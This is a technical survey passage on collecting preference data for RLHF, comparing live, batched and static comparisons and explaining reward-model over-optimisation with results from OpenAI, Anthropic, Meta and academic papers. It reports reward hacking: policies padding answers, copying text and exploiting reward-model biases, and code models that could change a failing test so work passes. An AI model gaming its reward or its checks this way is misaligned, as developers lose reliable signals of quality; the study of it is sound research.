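where $T$ is the number of frames the agent has experienced. The rate halves by 2 million frames and is down to a quarter by 6 million. The researchers wanted a reasonable reward model from the start, but they also wanted it to adapt as the agent reached new situations. On Atari games they went further and trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels (out of 5,500 in total), so that old labels wouldn't swamp new ones. Later teams mostly did the opposite and kept everything.

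They also tested collecting all the labels at the beginning. The labels in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so human error played no part. The agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

An agent that has just started Pong misses most balls, so early clips presumably show many lost points and few won. A reward model fitted only to those clips could learn that missing is bad without learning much about scoring. Christiano and colleagues don't spell this out, but it fits their explanation that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training rather than only once.

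It's unclear how far this applies to language models. The game agents' behaviour changed enormously, from acting at random to playing well. A language model already writes fluent text before RLHF, and the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point, so a static dataset might stay useful for longer.

### The first language models, and why live collection was hard

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tested this with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four responses each time.

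Training covered 2 million responses, and the researchers set a minimum number of labels for each point in the run. Once a fraction $t$ of the run was complete, the share of the outstanding labels that had to be in was

$$s(t)=1-(1-t)^2$$

Annotators had to supply three quarters of the labels still outstanding when training began by the time it was half finished. If they fell behind, training paused. The program kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for them. It refitted the reward model 19 times during training, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far.

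For comparison, the researchers trained other policies with the same number of labels, all on responses from the original model. With 5,000 labels on the style tasks, the two methods came out level. On summaries, with 60,000 labels, annotators preferred the policy with live data on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit and doesn't explain the difference.)

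This is weak evidence, though, because training runs varied a lot. The policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts. Random variation between runs seems a more likely explanation than doubling the data making the summaries worse. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a similar gap on an automatic measure of summary quality could be largely noise.

Live collection was also difficult to run. Labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning ran as one interleaved system, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch live collection off to find it. Quality control suffered most, because by the time Scale's checks identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels could already be in the reward model. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a run had finished.

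The summarization policy had learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were mainly checking for copied text, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate, and they blamed the live set-up for their failure to catch this. The new labels had the same fault as the old ones even though the data were as fresh as possible.

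They advised working in batches, keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains and collecting new comparisons only afterwards. This leaves days or weeks to check the labels before training on them.

### Batches and closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, took this advice a year later and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. They also worked much more closely with their annotators. Paid training showed new recruits the researchers' own choices on some comparisons and the reasons for them. After that, the researchers kept in touch through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements. Before comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

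Agreement between annotators and researchers improved a lot. In the 2019 project, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on Reddit summaries but with Scale's annotators only 46% of the time (guessing among four options would give 25%). In the new project, on pairs of summaries from one supervised model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). Across the whole training set, annotators' estimated agreement with researchers was lower, at 73%.

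Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from in each round and chose whatever seemed best at the time. Their published label counts add up to 10,790 comparisons for the first reward model, 41,914 for the second and 47,145 for the third. Only 2,599 of the third model's comparisons, or about 5.5%, involved a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the kind of policy the team was trying to improve. The rest compared human-written summaries, summaries from supervised models and the best of several samples from a supervised model.

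Annotators' standards can also shift when collection lasts many months. If a new policy wins more often in March than the old one did in January, the policy may have improved or the annotators may have become more lenient. Stiennon and colleagues included the same type of comparison, between their supervised model and the human-written summaries, in most batches. Neither the model nor the summaries changed with the latest policy, so a change in the win rate would suggest that the annotators' standards had shifted. The win rate stayed roughly constant.

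Their summaries were much better than those from 2019, but the project had also moved to larger models and changed the training algorithm, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the batches helped.

### Why static datasets spread anyway

Once OpenAI and Anthropic had released their comparisons, other researchers could do RLHF without hiring annotators. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) says off-policy collection is easier mainly because of these open datasets. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that repeated rounds are effective but expensive and slow. A team has to keep annotators available, show them each new policy's responses and wait for their answers before it can continue.

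By 2023, many preference comparisons were available to download. Meta's researchers counted 166,353 from Anthropic, 176,625 from OpenAI's summarisation work and 13,333 from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser. (The summarisation figure is far above the 64,832 in the original paper, probably because the release also includes evaluation data.) The Stanford Human Preferences dataset added another 74,882. People wrote all of its responses, so none of it is on-policy for any language model.

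Direct preference optimisation made training on a fixed dataset even easier, since it needs only a file of preference pairs and a starting model. Fixed datasets also suit research because they let researchers compare two methods on the same data. Anthropic ran most of its published experiments on a fixed portion of its comparisons, even though it was collecting new ones at the time.

### Anthropic's weekly cycle

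Bai and colleagues collected comparisons through conversation. Annotators chatted with a model, chose between two responses at each turn and continued from the one they had picked, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. The data came in three portions:

| Portion | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harm comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter model before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
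| Rejection sampling | The best of several samples (usually 16), according to a reward model trained on the base data | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Weekly | A succession of RLHF policies over about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The well-known weekly portion made up only about 14% of the total and contained no harm comparisons. In each cycle, the team trained new reward models and policies on the old and new comparisons together, instead of continuing with the previous week's models. Since RLHF tends to make a policy's responses more alike, the team kept several versions in use at once to preserve some variety.

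Bai and colleagues called their weekly cycle "online" training. Ziegler and colleagues had used "online" for continuous collection and would have called a weekly cycle batched, while Stiennon and colleagues described their own batches as "offline". These labels make the three papers' methods sound more different than they were, which may partly explain the simple account in which fresh data replaced static data.

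Annotators clearly preferred the policies from the weekly cycle to those trained on the frozen data. But the newer policies were trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so the team ran a fairer test. It used identical settings to train one policy on the 44,000 base helpfulness comparisons and another on an equal-sized mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three portions. Annotators again clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture.

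This is much better evidence than the summarisation result from 2019, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly refresh. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which the team could have done just once. The two runs also used different prompts for reinforcement learning, because each took them from its own dataset. And the pool of annotators changed during the project. Bai and colleagues thought that its quality had probably improved, which would favour the later data however the responses were produced. Comparing datasets of equal size with and without the weekly portion would have shown more about the effect of repeated rounds.

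The final reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the weekly data. As the policy improves, annotators increasingly choose between two good responses, and their choices become harder to predict.

Researchers also used this cycle outside text. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds with a virtual agent that people asked to build towers, starting from 55,000 recorded attempts. It leaves open how best to interleave training with human interaction.

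### Llama 2: rounds at scale

*Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had released. Meta collected them in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and said how much better their choice was. Meta asked for one comparison per prompt, rather than a ranking like InstructGPT's, because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. It sampled the two responses from different versions of the model, with different amounts of randomness, to make them more varied.

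Meta trained its first reward models on open static datasets while it was still collecting its own comparisons. It kept the open data in the mix afterward because it saw no sign of harm and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of outputs from the latest policies to keep the reward model accurate on the responses it would score next.

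This process produced five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For most of them, Meta sampled several responses to each prompt from the policy, used the reward model to select the best one, and fine-tuned the policy on the selected responses. Meta added PPO on top of this fine-tuning only at the end.

Meta trained one of these versions, V3, only on samples from V2, which made it worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poetry. Meta then added back the best samples from all earlier versions and says this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. These samples were responses used to fine-tune the policy, not comparisons used to train the reward model, but Meta ended up combining old and new data for both.

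The strength ratings make it possible to see where the reward models were reliable. Meta trained separate ones for helpfulness and safety and held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test them:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model's accuracy | Safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
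| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Meta's helpfulness model had an overall accuracy of 63% on Meta's own data and 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Part of the difference is probably that Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest rating. Meta kept these near-ties, and its models did little better than chance on them. Near-ties also became more common in later batches, which makes overall accuracy a bad way to follow progress across rounds. It can fall even if the reward model gets better at every level of difficulty.

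Llama 2 is evidence that repeated rounds are workable at scale, but it is weaker evidence that they work better than a single large collection. The amount of data grew and the training method changed from one version to the next, and Meta, unlike Anthropic, reports no test of the two approaches with equal amounts of data. Reward-model accuracy was also still rising with the amount of data when collection ended, so some of the benefit of later rounds may have come from having more comparisons.

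### Llama 3: edited responses and model-written data

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds that Meta ran for Llama 3. Annotators could now edit the response they had chosen to improve it. When they did, the prompt had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. This gives three preference pairs instead of the usual one.

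When both responses are bad, an edit shows what a better one would look like, which a plain comparison can't do. But a person has written part of the edited response, so it is no longer fully on-policy. Editing also takes longer than clicking on a choice.

Meta used older comparisons differently depending on what it was training. It trained the reward model on all of its preference data but ran direct preference optimisation mainly on the latest batches.

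By this stage, Meta says, most of the policy's training data was model-generated. Human annotation made up only 2.4% of the multilingual fine-tuning data. Typically, Meta sampled many responses from the best model so far and used the reward model to select among them. Repeating this made unwanted patterns visible. In the early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, which it then removed or rebalanced with simple rules.

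Meta also used filters other than the reward model. When it trained its largest model on code the model had written, the results didn't improve and could get worse. Meta then ran the code, passed any errors back to the model and kept only the dialogues whose solutions passed every check. This produced about a million examples, and around 20% of solutions were wrong at first but corrected after feedback. The check wasn't fully independent, because the model also wrote the tests and could respond to a failure by changing the test. For mathematics, Meta kept solutions that reached the correct answer.

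### Open versions of the method

Few academic teams can pay for new human comparisons every week. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) presents an open version of the iterative method, with public code. The team gathered and cleaned existing preference datasets and used them to fit a Bradley–Terry reward model and a second model that compares two responses directly. It then ran direct preference optimisation in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates new responses, a fitted model ranks them in place of a human annotator, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs.

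The open method generates new responses but takes all its human judgements from the original datasets. If the policy starts writing something those datasets don't cover, no annotator corrects the reward model. Anthropic and Meta collected new judgements as well as new responses, so their weekly human labels could still have been necessary even if the open method succeeds, and repeated rounds could still work if it fails.

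For each prompt, *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, draws four models at random from a pool, collects a response from each and has an AI judge label the responses. The paper describes the result as on-policy data, but the pool includes outside models as well as the institute's own, so the dataset is a mixture of on-policy and off-policy data.

### What developers disclose now

Public detail about preference collection has not kept up with practice. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers say about their data, finds that Anthropic's 2022 release held about 160,000 comparisons and that the company has given no volumes for its later work. Anthropic mentioned adding some non-English feedback for Claude 2 but not how much. Some accounts are more detailed, such as Meta's description of CharacterFlywheel, its project for improving chat characters over repeated rounds.

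Lambert describes how rounds work from the buyer's side. A smaller contract with a data vendor, at around $500,000, might deliver comparisons weekly for six weeks. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The buyer aims to see the data improving the model by week four or five. Inexperienced teams may miss that target and have to keep paying for comparisons between responses from models they don't trust. Teams must book annotators for mathematics and code weeks ahead, so they can't wait until their next policy is ready. How fresh the data are therefore depends partly on the vendor's schedule.

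According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human comparisons. Companies with popular products can also collect preferences by showing users two responses and asking which is better. Depending on the application, they train on those choices or use them only to evaluate models.

Developers now use rewards that a program can check alongside preference rewards. Lambert describes pairs in which the chosen response answers a mathematics problem correctly and the rejected one doesn't, or in which only the chosen response obeys an instruction such as starting every sentence with the letter g. Developers can also skip the pairs and reward the policy directly for passing the check, as the Tulu 3 team did in a final stage after preference training. A program that checks arithmetic doesn't need refitting when the policy changes, so this part of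 training avoids one of the main burdens of repeated rounds. But no program can similarly check whether advice is tactful or an explanation is clear, so developers still depend on somebody's judgement of those qualities, or on a model's imitation of it.

Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. So an auditor who knows that a model went through several rounds of preference training can't tell from that alone whether people judged the responses in all, some or none of those rounds.

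## Why does a reward model need new comparisons as the policy changes?

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses from an earlier policy. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, so its responses become less like the ones annotators compared. The reward model scores these unfamiliar responses less reliably, and training makes this worse by favouring whatever the reward model overrates. Comparisons between the new responses let developers correct those scores.

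### How training finds the reward model's errors

Suppose annotators have compared answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one because it contained more information. A reward model fitted to these pairs may reward length itself. This does little harm at first, since longer answers in that range are better on the whole. But training the policy on this reward makes its answers longer, and they soon reach 400 words. No annotator has compared answers of that length, so the reward model extrapolates from shorter ones. Both padding and information now raise the score, but padding is easier to produce, so the answers eventually get worse while their scores keep rising.

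*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also mentions that in other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

Picking high scores also has a cost on familiar responses. Suppose each score is the response's real quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. A response that scores $s$ points above average then has an expected quality above average of

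$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the reward model's errors have the same variance as response quality, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, and the other 2 points are error. If the errors have four times the variance of quality, as they might on unfamiliar responses, the response is on average only 0.8 points better.

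Random error of this kind wastes some of the optimisation, but it can't make quality fall, because a higher score still predicts a better response. Quality falls only if the relation between score and quality changes, as it did with length. Gao and colleagues think this change causes most of the decline they measured.

### Two curves for over-optimisation

Measuring the decline with real annotators would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues simulated the annotators. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs with it and held out a tenth. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the policies' gold scores.

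They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL weight $\beta$ in earlier sections) depend on the proxy and the method. Quality starts to fall sooner when $\beta$ is larger. The best-of-$n$ curve was chosen using results up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested up to $n=60{,}000$, which makes its good fit more convincing than if it had been chosen afterwards.

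As an illustration with invented constants, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$. Quality peaks where $1-0.4d=0$, at $d=2.5$, and is back to its starting level at $d=5$. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so each distance corresponds to a number of samples:

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Real quality (start = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
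| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Sixteen samples, the number Anthropic usually drew for its rejection-sampling data, would achieve about four fifths of the possible gain. Nobody will draw 200 billion samples, so best-of-$n$ is unlikely to undo all its progress if the constants are similar to these. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. It also needs more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't imply the same amount of over-optimisation under both methods.

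The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, which means that a developer who watches only that score has no warning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. It found that the curve used to describe over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

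### What more data and larger models change

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$. In the illustration, halving $\beta$ to 0.1 would move the peak to $d=5$ and double its height to 2.5. More comparisons also helped, although the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

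Quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) combines data and distance in one formula. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

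up to constant factors. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters closely. It implies that moving the policy further helps only until the comparisons run out of information, and that this limit rises very slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5, so if the constants stay the same, the best achievable performance rises by about 12%. That is a poor return on ten times as much labelling. The formula only counts comparisons, however, and has no term for which policy wrote the responses, so it can't show whether fresh ones would do better.

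All these experiments probably understate how much over-optimisation occurs with real annotators. A gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas people sometimes prefer a response that only looks good, like the answers with dead links in Anthropic's data. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out this second source of over-optimisation.

### What another round should buy

Gao and colleagues also worked out what their reinforcement-learning curve predicts for repeated rounds. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ with a newly fitted reward model, that distances add up across rounds, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The gains then add up to

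$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

At a fixed total distance, going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$ to the predicted quality, and so does going from two to four. Taken literally, the formula implies that $k$ rounds multiply the highest achievable quality by $k$, because every round starts again at the bottom of the same curve. Gao and colleagues say the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds.

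In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds directly, again with simulated labels. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preference labels. In each of four rounds, they drew pairs of responses from the latest policy for 1,000 instructions, labelled the pairs, refitted the reward model and trained the policy.

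Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth. For most methods, improvement slowed after three rounds, so the gains didn't keep multiplying as the simple formula implies. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round, which supports Anthropic's and Meta's practice of keeping old comparisons for the reward model. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was also robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

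Some of the improvement across rounds could come from having more comparisons rather than newer ones, and pooling makes the two effects hard to separate. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues' models barely learned anything with fewer than about 2,000, though that threshold may not apply to a different set-up.

### Fresh responses without fresh judgements

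A new round of comparisons adds both new responses and new judgements of them. Several experiments have changed only the responses, which helps separate their effect from that of the new judgements.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained policies with the same loss in two ways. The offline method used a fixed set of labelled pairs. The online method had the current policy write two new responses at each step, and a preference model fitted to the same fixed pairs picked the winner. Both methods therefore relied on the same original labels, which came from a simulated gold judge instead of human raters.

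The online policies still reached a higher peak on all four datasets, and they were generally better at any given KL divergence, most clearly for summaries and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so tuning doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers then tested whether the online method's advantage came simply from seeing more varied responses. They saved all of its pairs, shuffled them and trained offline on them. This helped very little, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm, which is encouraging for developers who refresh their data weekly rather than at every step.

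Low quality alone doesn't seem to explain the result with the fixed responses. Training on pairs written by the strong final policies and labeled by the gold judge barely improved the starting model, while training on pairs written by a policy close to the starting one did help. So whether the current policy might write the responses seems to matter more than how good they are.

The most direct evidence for refreshing the judgements is a side result that the preference model agreed with the gold judge less and less often as the online policy moved away from the original data. This loss of accuracy is a likely reason the online method eventually over-optimised. Generating new responses helped the policy learn from the old judgements but didn't stop those judgements going out of date.

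A more recent comparison, in *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), found a smaller effect. The researchers had EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, write 64 responses per prompt, scored them with an existing reward model, and used the scores to build pairs for DPO. They then repeated this with responses from another model, aya-3B. When EuroLLM was trained on all seven languages together, its benchmark scores rose by an average of about 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 points with aya's. On Danish, however, scores rose more with aya's responses (1.7 points) than with its own (1.1 points).

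Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the responses matters, rather than their quality. The test can't establish this, because aya has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM and they didn't also train aya on EuroLLM's responses. The differences are also small and vary a lot from language to language.

They also tried generating new responses during training, on Danish tasks only. The resulting model scored within 0.2 points of the starting model, while the model trained on fixed pairs gained about 0.6. They attribute this to the policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases, which nobody was correcting. The online version had only 16 responses per prompt to choose from, and they call the result suggestive. Still, it is some evidence that training on new responses can give worse results when the reward model stays fixed.

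### How far accuracy falls on unfamiliar comparisons

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models on preference datasets that they hadn't been fitted to. One of their models, with 8 billion parameters, learned from HelpSteer3:

| Test data | Fitted to HelpSteer3 | Same model fitted to the test dataset's own training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 79.3% |
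| UltraFeedback (labels based on GPT-4's ratings) | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 61.0% | 72.6% |

Accuracy fell by 18 points between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's data, but the last column shows that nearly 7 of those points arose because Anthropic's labels are harder for any model of this kind to predict. The other 12 or so came from training on the wrong data.

These datasets differ in their prompts, annotators and responses. Preferred responses, for example, average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 but only 56 in Anthropic's data. When a policy drifts, the prompts and annotators can stay the same, so the 12-point loss is not a good estimate of the loss from one round of reinforcement learning. Still, high accuracy on held-out pairs from the old data doesn't show that the reward model will work on new responses.

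### What theory promises

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe two general problems with learning from a static dataset. The dataset may not cover the relevant choices, and the policy that produced it may differ from the policy one wants to learn. Collecting data during training can fix both, but the learner then has to spend some effort trying options that may turn out badly.

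Guarantees for language models need strong assumptions. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that draws pairs from the current policy, labels them and applies a DPO-style loss. The paper proves that a version with an extra KL penalty gets within $\varepsilon$ of its best possible value after a number of samples proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(\varepsilon^{-1})$, ignoring slower-growing factors. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes somewhat more than ten times as many samples.

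The proof assumes:

- that only the last layer of the network changes, while the features it works on stay fixed
- that the weights stay within a set distance of where they started
- that any change to the weights noticeably changes the probabilities of the responses

The third assumption fails if the policy collapses onto a single response, and RLHF tends to make responses more alike. The proof also relies heavily on the extra penalty. Without it, the proof covers only policies whose implied reward gap between any two responses stays below about 0.35 (a predicted preference of at most 59%), and most useful training would exceed that limit.

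Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee concerns only reaching the best value of a training objective. It doesn't cover cases where annotators are wrong or their preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

### When old comparisons are enough

A static dataset may be enough if the policy doesn't move far. In the illustration above, over-optimisation removes 20% of the gain the policy would otherwise have made at $d=1$, compared with 50% at the peak. Live collection made no difference in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks. Fixed data can also help because, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, outside responses can expose a model to behaviour it wouldn't yet reliably produce. A policy that never solves a type of problem can't learn the solution from comparisons between its own failures.

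A KL penalty is the easiest protection to add, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it acted like stopping early. It made the policy settle earlier on the same curve without raising the curve. In the illustration, a well-chosen penalty would stop the policy at a quality of 1.25, whereas a better reward model could allow a higher quality. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

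Developers can also fit several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose three reward models give one response 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5, and another 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7. The first response has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum. Training on the minimum makes it harder for the policy to gain reward from an error that only one or two of the models make. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles, and Wolf and colleagues call the approach promising but describe the improvements the paper found as limited. An ensemble doesn't help if all its members make the same mistake, which is likely if they all learned from the same comparisons. It also multiplies the compute needed for scoring.

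Another option is to make a single reward model transfer better. Le and colleagues tried this by keeping the reward model's hidden states close to those of the pretrained model, in experiments where a smaller model supplied the labels. For reward models fitted to HelpSteer3 pairs, the method raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 54.4% to 61.2% with a Llama model but lowered it from 59.4% to 56.8% with a Qwen model, so developers can't count on it to replace new comparisons.

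But a new round is expensive. At the vendor prices Lambert gives, one weekly batch costs about $83,000 before any training. Refitting the reward model on all the data so far also takes more computation each time. With batches of equal size, four rounds process ten batches in total (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), compared with four if each round used only its own batch. Then the policy has to be trained and evaluated again. If the gains level off after about three rounds, as they did for Wolf and colleagues, later rounds may not be worth it unless the prompts or goals have also changed.

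### Choosing which pairs to label next

Labels are expensive, so developers want to collect them for the most informative pairs. The simplest rule is to pick the pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least confidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's information about the score gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so one label at $p=0.5$ gives about as much information as 25 labels at $p=0.99$.

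A reward model may predict 50% for a pair of responses because it has too little data, or because it has correctly learned that people have no preference between them. More labels help only in the first case. Choosing pairs to label by uncertainty alone could therefore fill a batch with near-ties, and Meta's reward models did little better than chance on near-ties even after training on them.

Disagreement between several reward models is a better guide to which pairs to label than an average prediction near 50%. If four models all predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first clip, a label can't show which model is right. If two predict 10% and two predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but a label provides about half a bit of information about which two to believe. Christiano and colleagues used roughly this method in 2017, asking people to compare the pairs on which their reward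 models' predictions varied most. They called it a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Both rules may miss the most dangerous errors. If every reward model has learned to reward length, they will all confidently score a padded answer above a concise one. To find such errors, developers can have people compare the current policy's highest-scoring responses with ordinary ones. When the annotators disagree with the scores, similar pairs are good candidates for the next batch. Developers use known errors to retrieve further pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2, the family that supplied Zhang and colleagues' reward model.

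The best pairs for training a policy may be quite different from the best pairs for improving a reward model. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs with a wide gap, matching the highest-scoring of their 64 responses with one about two standard deviations below the average score. This makes sense if the scores are broadly right and the aim is to teach the policy the difference. But annotators' judgments of such pairs would reveal little about the reward model, because most of its predictions for them are already confident.

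Whatever selection rule they use, developers need to keep some randomly chosen pairs for testing. A batch chosen for difficulty will make the reward model look less accurate than it is on ordinary responses, and accuracy may appear to fall between rounds only because the selection got better at finding hard cases.

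## How does multi-stage annotation work, and which stages improve the labels?

Choosing which pairs to label is one of several stages between a prompt and a preference pair that is fit for training. Each stage targets a different error:

| Stage | Error it targets |
|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Data about requests that users rarely make |
| Sampling responses | Pairs that are too alike to compare, or unlike anything the policy writes |
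| Filtering pairs | Paying for judgements that carry no information |
| Writing guidelines | Annotators applying different standards |
| Qualifying annotators | Judgements by people who can't tell which answer is right |
| Judging | Choices that rest on a first impression |
| Second review | Slips and careless work |
| Resolving disagreement | Labels that depend on who happened to get the pair |
| Rewriting responses | A bad response marked as chosen because the other was worse |

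Few developers describe all of this. Two papers from Nvidia give the fullest public account of how people produce such labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 7,118 pairs, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of 40,476.

### Finding pairs worth judging

Wang and colleagues took the prompts for HelpSteer3 from two public collections of real users' conversations with chatbots. They controlled the mix by topic and complexity, or by language for the code and multilingual prompts. One collection ends in April 2023, when chatbots were weaker, and they suspect its users may have asked for simpler things. Simple requests are poor prompts for comparing responses because most models answer them about equally well.

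The two responses in each pair came from different models in a pool of 17. The responses are therefore more likely to differ clearly, but a developer who uses these pairs to train a model outside the pool gets no on-policy data.

Some pairs differ too little to judge. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found conversations in which the user's request was vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. They discarded such pairs when the annotator couldn't pick the better response.

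Nvidia's annotators also had to skip whole topics, including medical, legal and financial advice and anything that needed knowledge from after July 2024. A reward model fitted to HelpSteer3 is therefore trained on very few examples in which a careful medical answer is preferred to a careless one. Someone with only the pairs might notice the gap but couldn't tell it was deliberate, because the reason is in the guidelines.

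### Guidelines

Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, annotators prioritize overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. They may use length only to break a tie on all three. The guidelines also cover difficult cases, such as one in which a user asks who won football's Euro 2024. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while another names England but gets both details right. Annotators should prefer the first response, even though it contains more mistakes, because the user asked about the winner.

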